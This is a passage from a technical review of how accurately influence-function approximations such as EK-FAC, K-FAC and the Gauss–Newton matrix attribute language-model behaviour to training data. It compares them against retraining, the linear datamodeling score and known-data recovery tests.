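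The test therefore gives good evidence that curvature improves the scores and that EK-FAC captures enough of it to compete with LiSSA. It doesn't show that EK-FAC is close to the exact inverse, because LiSSA is also approximate and the two methods could do equally well for different reasons. LiSSA avoids EK-FAC's independence assumptions, but stopping it early introduces an error that Bae and colleagues describe as equivalent to extra damping.

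The reference is also less certain for the language model. Grosse and colleagues weren't confident that they could solve the PBRF's objective accurately for large models, so they approximated the solution with many Adam steps. An inaccurate reference would probably lower the correlation for every method, which makes the absolute correlations hard to interpret, but the advantage over the dot product is still meaningful.

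The 500 random sequences also differ from the high-scoring ones that users of the method care about. Grosse and colleagues' analysis of extreme scores uses the top 0.01% of sequences, and a random sample of 500 would contain 0.05 of these on average. Searching for the highest scores tends to select sequences that the method overrates. Many high-scoring sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens looked irrelevant to the query, and Grosse and colleagues couldn't tell whether these scores reflected algorithmic errors or real influence. Correlation doesn't test the size of the scores either, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

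They didn't run this test on their models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. Many of their most striking examples come from the 52-billion-parameter model, whose scores also rely on the additional splitting of the EK-FAC factors. Because they leave open how well the PBRF reflects training, even a perfect correlation would show only that the scores track the PBRF.

### How much curvature links the layers

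EK-FAC discards all curvature between weight matrices. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured how much a similar simplification changes the true Hessian, H. To multiply H by a vector v without storing H, they compute the gradient with the weights shifted slightly along v and again with them shifted against it, then divide the difference by the distance between the two points.

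To test the block-diagonal assumption, they drew a random vector v covering the whole model and computed Hv. For each transformer layer, they then set v to zero everywhere else, multiplied by H again, and compared the two results within that layer. If H had no terms linking the layers, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine similarity 1.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
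|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned code model, 1.3 billion parameters | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

In the code model, only the last layer had a substantially higher cosine similarity. Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations, including those used for influence functions, can fail badly.

These numbers are only indirect evidence about EK-FAC, because the test used H, which includes the residual term R. R can link layers strongly. In the two-weight model, the entry linking the layers is 2 in H but only 1 in G. Some of the measured coupling may therefore come from R, which the Gauss–Newton approximation already drops. However, EK-FAC uses a separate block for each weight matrix, so it also drops links within a transformer layer that this test kept.

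The error also depends on the use of random directions. When the test examines one of Qwen's 28 layers, most of v lies in the other 27, and their contributions add up. A cosine similarity of 0.31 means that terms within the layer supply about a tenth of the product's squared length. If all the layers were the same size, this would happen even if entries linking two layers were typically only a little over half as large as entries within one. That is still strong coupling, but the relative error is close to 1 largely because there are 27 other layers contributing. Influence scores use gradients, which are far from random, so their error could be larger or smaller.

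Finally, the test multiplies by H, whereas an influence score uses a damped inverse. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.1, dropping the link between layers made the predicted effect on the added example almost six times too small. With λ = 10, the same omission changes the prediction by less than 1%, because damping dominates both matrices. Converting an error in the product into an error in the score therefore requires knowing the damping and the gradient.

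For the code model, the reported figures also imply a within-layer product about 0.7 times as long as the full product and almost perpendicular to it. The two should on average partly align, because the parts of v in different layers are independent. Unrelated numerical errors could produce this pattern if they dominated both vectors. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of their method at around 0.01 in 16-bit arithmetic, and the products here have a length of only about 0.004 per layer. They fine-tuned the code model in mixed precision, so rounding may explain part of the result. The Qwen figures don't show this inconsistency and are the better evidence.

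### Solving with the exact matrices

Granziol and Juarev also estimated how H's eigenvalues are distributed in much larger models. For OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, they found very large negative eigenvalues. G has none, so these come from R, whose most negative eigenvalue must be at least as far below zero. This is direct evidence that R isn't always negligible in a large language model. But they describe the result as only indicative. They used short passages from Wikipedia rather than the model's training data, which they didn't know, and R should be larger on text the model predicts less well.

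Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, used influence scores to trace the outputs of models that process both images and text, working with about 600 million of the models' parameters. They first applied conjugate gradients to H. This solver assumes that all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive, but it repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early. As they raised the iteration limit from 10 to 40 and then 160, the largest influence score rose from 0.19 to 0.35 and then 3.31. None of the top ten training examples at 10 iterations were in the top ten at 160.

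Switching to G removed the negative curvature but didn't give them a usable solver. Even with substantial damping, the remaining error didn't fall reliably, and each solve took much more compute than the alternatives. G is safe to invert in principle, but an iterative method can still stall in G's flat directions. The plain solver was impractical in their setting, but this doesn't rule out other solvers. Grosse and colleagues got useful scores from LiSSA on their 810-million-parameter language model.

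Yao and colleagues then tried the empirical Fisher, built from 32 training gradients, and it passed every numerical check. The solver's remaining error was about one part in a million, and rankings from separate groups of 32 examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. Yet multiplying a test gradient by the damped inverse hardly changed its direction (cosine similarity 0.987). The 32 gradients were almost perpendicular and spanned a tiny fraction of the parameter space, so the damping term determined nearly all of the inverse's effect. The rankings were stable because they were close to plain gradient similarity, so stable rankings are poor evidence that a method has captured the curvature.

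They settled on EK-FAC and checked it in small controlled cases where they could write out the full target matrix. The cosine similarity was between 0.997 and 0.9996, so EK-FAC can be very accurate, but they had no reference at full scale, where the exact solves had failed. Bao and colleagues found much weaker agreement on a small transformer, so this accuracy may not carry over. Yao and colleagues list stronger validation against retraining as future work.

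### A bound that leaves out the main error

A mathematical guarantee would help where exact solves are out of reach. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound on the error that EK-FAC makes in an IHVP. They write G = QΛ_trueQᵀ and Ĝ = QΛ_EKQᵀ, with the same eigenvectors Q in both, and obtain

‖(G + λI)⁻¹v − (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹v‖ ≤ ‖(Λ_true + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ_EK + λI)⁻¹‖ · ‖v‖.

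They conclude that the error depends only on how well EK-FAC estimates the eigenvalues, and that for large models it is much smaller than LiSSA's.

The algebra is correct, but assuming that EK-FAC and G share eigenvectors excludes almost every source of error. EK-FAC measures the average squared pseudo-gradient along each of its eigenvectors q, which equals qᵀGq. If every q were an eigenvector of G, these values would be the true eigenvalues, so EK-FAC would be exact apart from sampling noise and the bound would be close to zero. In practice, EK-FAC takes its eigenvectors from the block-diagonal and Kronecker approximations and never corrects them.

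In the two-weight model, the block-diagonal approximation uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and correctly measures a curvature of 1 along each. But G's eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Because the approximation uses the wrong directions, its predicted effect is almost six times too small at λ = 0.1, even with correct curvature measurements.

Even if G and Ĝ have different eigenvectors, the difference between their damped inverses is (G + λI)⁻¹(Ĝ − G)(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹, so the error is at most ‖Ĝ − G‖ · ‖v‖/λ². This bound is weak. In the two-weight model, the bound for the added example's gradient is 100, while the actual error is 6.4.

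The comparison with LiSSA doesn't follow either. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that EK-FAC needs no iterative refinement, but this means only that its error is fixed, not necessarily small. Their own bound for LiSSA shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes EK-FAC's inverse Hessian-vector product as biased and uses it as a starting point. With a step size of 1, matching damping and an initial guess of zero, the first step of the paper's ASTRA method gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Hundreds of further steps then move this answer towards the solution for G + λI, and the distance it moves estimates EK-FAC's error for that gradient.

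## Tests against retraining and known training data

People who use influence scores usually want to know what a model would have done without some of its training data. The direct test is to remove the data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. A poor match can come from replacing the Hessian H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, from approximating G with EK-FAC, from using a local formula for a large change, or from random variation between training runs.

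### Measuring the effect of removing data

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example, but even two runs on identical data produce different models because the initial weights and batch order are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore describe training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models.

This variation can easily hide a single example's effect. Suppose f varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and removing an example shifts its average by 0.01σ. If we compare R runs that include the example with R runs that don't, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). R must be at least 80,000 for the shift to reach two standard errors.

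The average prediction can also miss part of an example's effect. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. The order of the data matters too. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the same example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late. Some of that variation may be real, since an example can matter more at one point in a run than at another.

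The linear datamodeling score (LDS) strengthens the signal by removing many examples at once. A typical test has four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average f over them.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the influence scores of its examples.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured averages, then average over queries.

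If each of 1,617 examples has an effect of 0.01σ with random sign, the totals for random halves differ by about 0.2σ. Averaging over 50 seeds reduces the noise to 0.14σ, which makes these differences measurable. Even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.82 with the measured averages, so noise alone can keep the LDS below 1. The LDS also ignores the size of the scores, and it tests a formula for infinitesimal changes on the removal of half the data.

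### Adding one approximation at a time

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to find out which approximation reduces accuracy the most. They trained small networks with tanh units on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 models per setting. The networks were small enough for the researchers to compute influence scores with the full H, then with G, block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

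They also measured each matrix's curvature error by multiplying a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by H, and checking how far the result was from the original gradient. Matrices with lower curvature error generally had a higher LDS. H did about as well as G or better, followed by block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

The table shows each of the four replacements' share of the total change between H and K-FAC, for networks with eight layers of 16 units. Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

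| Replacement | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H by G | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| G by block-diagonal G | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Block-diagonal G by EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC by K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The negative entry means that the LDS rose slightly at that step. The percentages are shares of the total LDS loss, so 71.6% doesn't mean that the LDS itself fell by 71.6%. The total also differs between columns, and it was smaller by 1,000 epochs because the five matrices gave similar scores by then.

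After 10 epochs, replacing H with G barely changed the curvature error but caused most of the drop in LDS. The network had not yet fitted the data, and the residual term R was still a large part of H. By 1,000 epochs, R had shrunk and dropping it had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that G can discard information that matters for retraining. H gave a higher LDS at 10 epochs even though the inversion method removed only eigenvalues within 10⁻⁴ of zero and kept negative eigenvalues of larger magnitude.

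It isn't obvious which stage a language model resembles. In a language model, R would be small mainly if the model's errors averaged out, not because it fitted every example. This experiment doesn't test whether the errors average out.

The percentages may also not carry over to language models because Hong and colleagues tested no transformers and left out damping, which can hide a small R. The 71.6% comes from deep networks early in training, where the measurements are least certain. Some shares also change erratically between similar networks. In the shallowest networks, after 100 epochs, the block-diagonal step caused 9% of the LDS loss at width 16 and 47% at width 32.

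The finding about depth is more solid. The part of G that links different layers grew strongly as the networks became deeper. Unlike Granziol and Juarev's test, this measurement used G itself, so R can't explain the coupling between layers.

### Solving for G more accurately

Using the full H is impractical in larger networks, but ASTRA, the iterative solver that starts from EK-FAC's solution, can approach the exact solution for G + λI. Wang and colleagues compared the LDS of ASTRA and EK-FAC at the same damping. Both methods approximate the solution for the same matrix, so the comparison separates EK-FAC's error from any error caused by G.

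The experiments covered seven settings, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which required fine-tuning 1,000 models to obtain the reference. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of them. It reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over models trained with different seeds. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. However, EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so the gain may be much smaller for a transformer.

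Wang and colleagues also tested which directions in parameter space matter. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they kept only the part of each IHVP that lay in directions with eigenvalues above a threshold. This lowered the LDS considerably, so the low-eigenvalue directions carry much of the useful information. Stopping a solver early loses some of that information, because J steps of size α have roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping.

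Some of EK-FAC's failure to predict retraining can therefore be avoided while keeping G. But an LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 is still short of a perfect score of 1, and ASTRA's results can't show how much of the shortfall comes from R, the local formula, or noise in the retrained models.

### Retraining language models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) and OLMo-3 (7 billion). They trained each model for 16 more updates on 512 sequences from Wikipedia. They repeated the run 50 times from the same starting weights, each time leaving one sequence out of its batch, and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences.

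Everything else in the run stayed the same, so random variation couldn't hide the small effects. This reference, trajectory-specific leave-one-out, measures a sequence's effect in one particular run rather than its average effect over many runs. The accuracy measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across the 50 sequences.

Quirke and colleagues instead used the LDS. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and averaged the results over 50 queries. Both groups compared EK-FAC with methods that use more information about the training run:

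- MAGIC differentiates the query's loss through every training step.
- AdamW-influence also follows the updates, including the way the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients.
- SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats curvature and gradients as constant within each.

TrackStar, like EK-FAC, uses only one set of weights. It compresses the gradients and estimates curvature with the empirical Fisher. The table's first three columns of numbers are leave-one-out correlations from Liu and colleagues, and the last is the LDS from Quirke and colleagues.

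| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | OLMo-3, 7B | GPT-2, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 | – | – | 0.98 |
| AdamW-influence, all coordinates | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled coordinates | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | – | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

EK-FAC clearly has some ability to predict the results of retraining, but methods that follow the training run closely predict them better. SOURCE's result on Qwen2.5 shows that accounting for the run only roughly can work worse than ignoring it. The two figures for EK-FAC on GPT-2 aren't comparable, because the training runs and the amounts of removed data differ.

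Like EK-FAC, MAGIC extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in each example's weight, and it reaches an LDS of 0.98, so the extrapolation introduces very little error for these subsets. EK-FAC's lower score must come mostly from calculating the wrong rate of change. That error could come from G, from EK-FAC's approximation of G, or from using only the final weights.

The final weights are a particularly poor guide when training is short. Consider gradient descent with step size η in a direction of constant curvature s. If we give an example a little extra weight for k steps, the response is proportional to

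(1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ)/s.

After many steps this approaches 1/s, as the influence formula assumes. But if ηsk is small, the response is about ηk, regardless of the curvature. Sixteen updates at a low learning rate are probably closer to this case in most directions, though AdamW complicates the calculation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a related result without assuming a convex loss: under certain conditions, influence functions approximate differentiation through the run if training lasts long enough. These short fine-tuning tests may therefore understate how well EK-FAC would do on a longer run.

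Neither comparison includes the plain dot product of gradients, so they don't show how much EK-FAC's curvature adds. Liu and colleagues also used only one seed per model. The decline from GPT-2 to OLMo-3 could reflect model size, family, tokeniser or earlier training, since the models differ in all four.

EK-FAC isn't always faster. On GPT-2, MAGIC took 1,265 seconds to score the 64 queries and EK-FAC took 17, and MAGIC ran out of memory on the larger models. But on OLMo-3, AdamW-influence with sampled coordinates took 170 seconds and full EK-FAC took 3,444. However, the methods that follow training need access to the run, so someone with only a model's released weights can't use them to study its pretraining.

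### Recovering known training data

Another kind of test checks whether influence scores identify training examples that are known to matter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical phenomenon or supported a particular fact. They kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data answered correctly and the model trained without those sentences got wrong.

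For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version, and counted how many of the top ten contained the phenomenon. For the model trained on the most data, the best method's results were:

| Target | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
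| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested. It did best on all four grammatical phenomena and came close to TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest. This supports using curvature on pretraining data. But BM25, a standard keyword search, found relevant sentences for reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on questions. Reflexives are easy for BM25 because the two versions of the query differ in exactly the word that the target sentences contain.

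The scores can be right even when the share is low, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". The training sentences behind a fact are even harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the relevant facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, so the models had other ways of reaching many answers. Each model was trained with only one seed, so chance may also explain some of the facts that the filtered model appeared to lose.

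Sindlinger and colleagues also computed their scores differently from Grosse and colleagues, compressing the gradients with random projections and scaling them to equal length. The scaling gave more weight to very short texts, and 22% of the top results for facts on Wikipedia were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. In a small check, a version that kept full training gradients ranked sentences quite differently, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75, but found no more target sentences, so compression alone probably doesn't explain the weak results.

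The study used K-FAC rather than EK-FAC because refitting the eigenvalues made almost no difference. In a test on 500,000 sentences per phenomenon, the average share of target sentences in the top ten was 56.1% with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. On the digit networks, refitting the eigenvalues had recovered a sizeable part of the LDS loss. These results are compatible because the number of target sentences in the top ten can stay the same even when many scores change.

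### Failures with other approximations

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings, which included searching fine-tuning data for harmful examples. They blamed errors in the IHVP, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

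The IHVP errors aren't direct evidence against G or EK-FAC, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned small adapters and used other estimators, such as DataInf. DataInf starts from the empirical Fisher and replaces the inverse of an average with the average of many inverses. If the squared gradient in some direction is 0 on half of the examples and 1 on the rest, and λ = 0.1, the inverse of the damped average is 1/0.6, or 1.67, but the average of the separate inverses is 5.45. This step can therefore cause large errors even when the starting matrix is good.

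The convergence problem doesn't affect the PBRF, although the PBRF isn't the same as retraining.

The objection to the definition applies to every curvature matrix, including an exact H. Influence scores measure the predicted change in f, not just the size of the parameter change. But f is usually the log-probability of one completion, and the training example that most affects it need not be the harmful one, so a test that counts harmful examples can fail even if the scores predict retraining correctly.

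### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the inverse in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They use noisy gradient steps to sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, and record f and the loss on each training example for each set. If the loss on an example tends to be low when f is high, giving that example more weight should raise f. The influence score is proportional to minus the covariance between f and the example's loss.

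This is closely related to the usual formula. If f and the loss are linear over the sampled region, and the samples are Gaussian with covariance (G + λI)⁻¹, then the covariance between f and the loss is ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L. When those conditions fail, the samples can still reflect R, links between layers and other features that EK-FAC omits. The method matched or beat EK-FAC in some retraining tests, which suggests that representing the loss surface more accurately improves predictions.

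The main drawback of sampling is that every sample requires computing the loss on every training example under consideration. For ten million sequences, 1,000 samples would take ten billion forward passes. EK-FAC needs one gradient per sequence, and a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so searching the corpus by sampling would take over 300 times as much computation as with EK-FAC.

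Sampling noise also makes it harder to find the few most influential sequences. With 1,000 independent samples, an unrelated sequence will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with the query by chance. Among ten million such sequences, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.16, so a weak but real influence could easily rank below it. The result also depends on how far the sampler can move from the trained weights, a choice that plays much the same role as λ.
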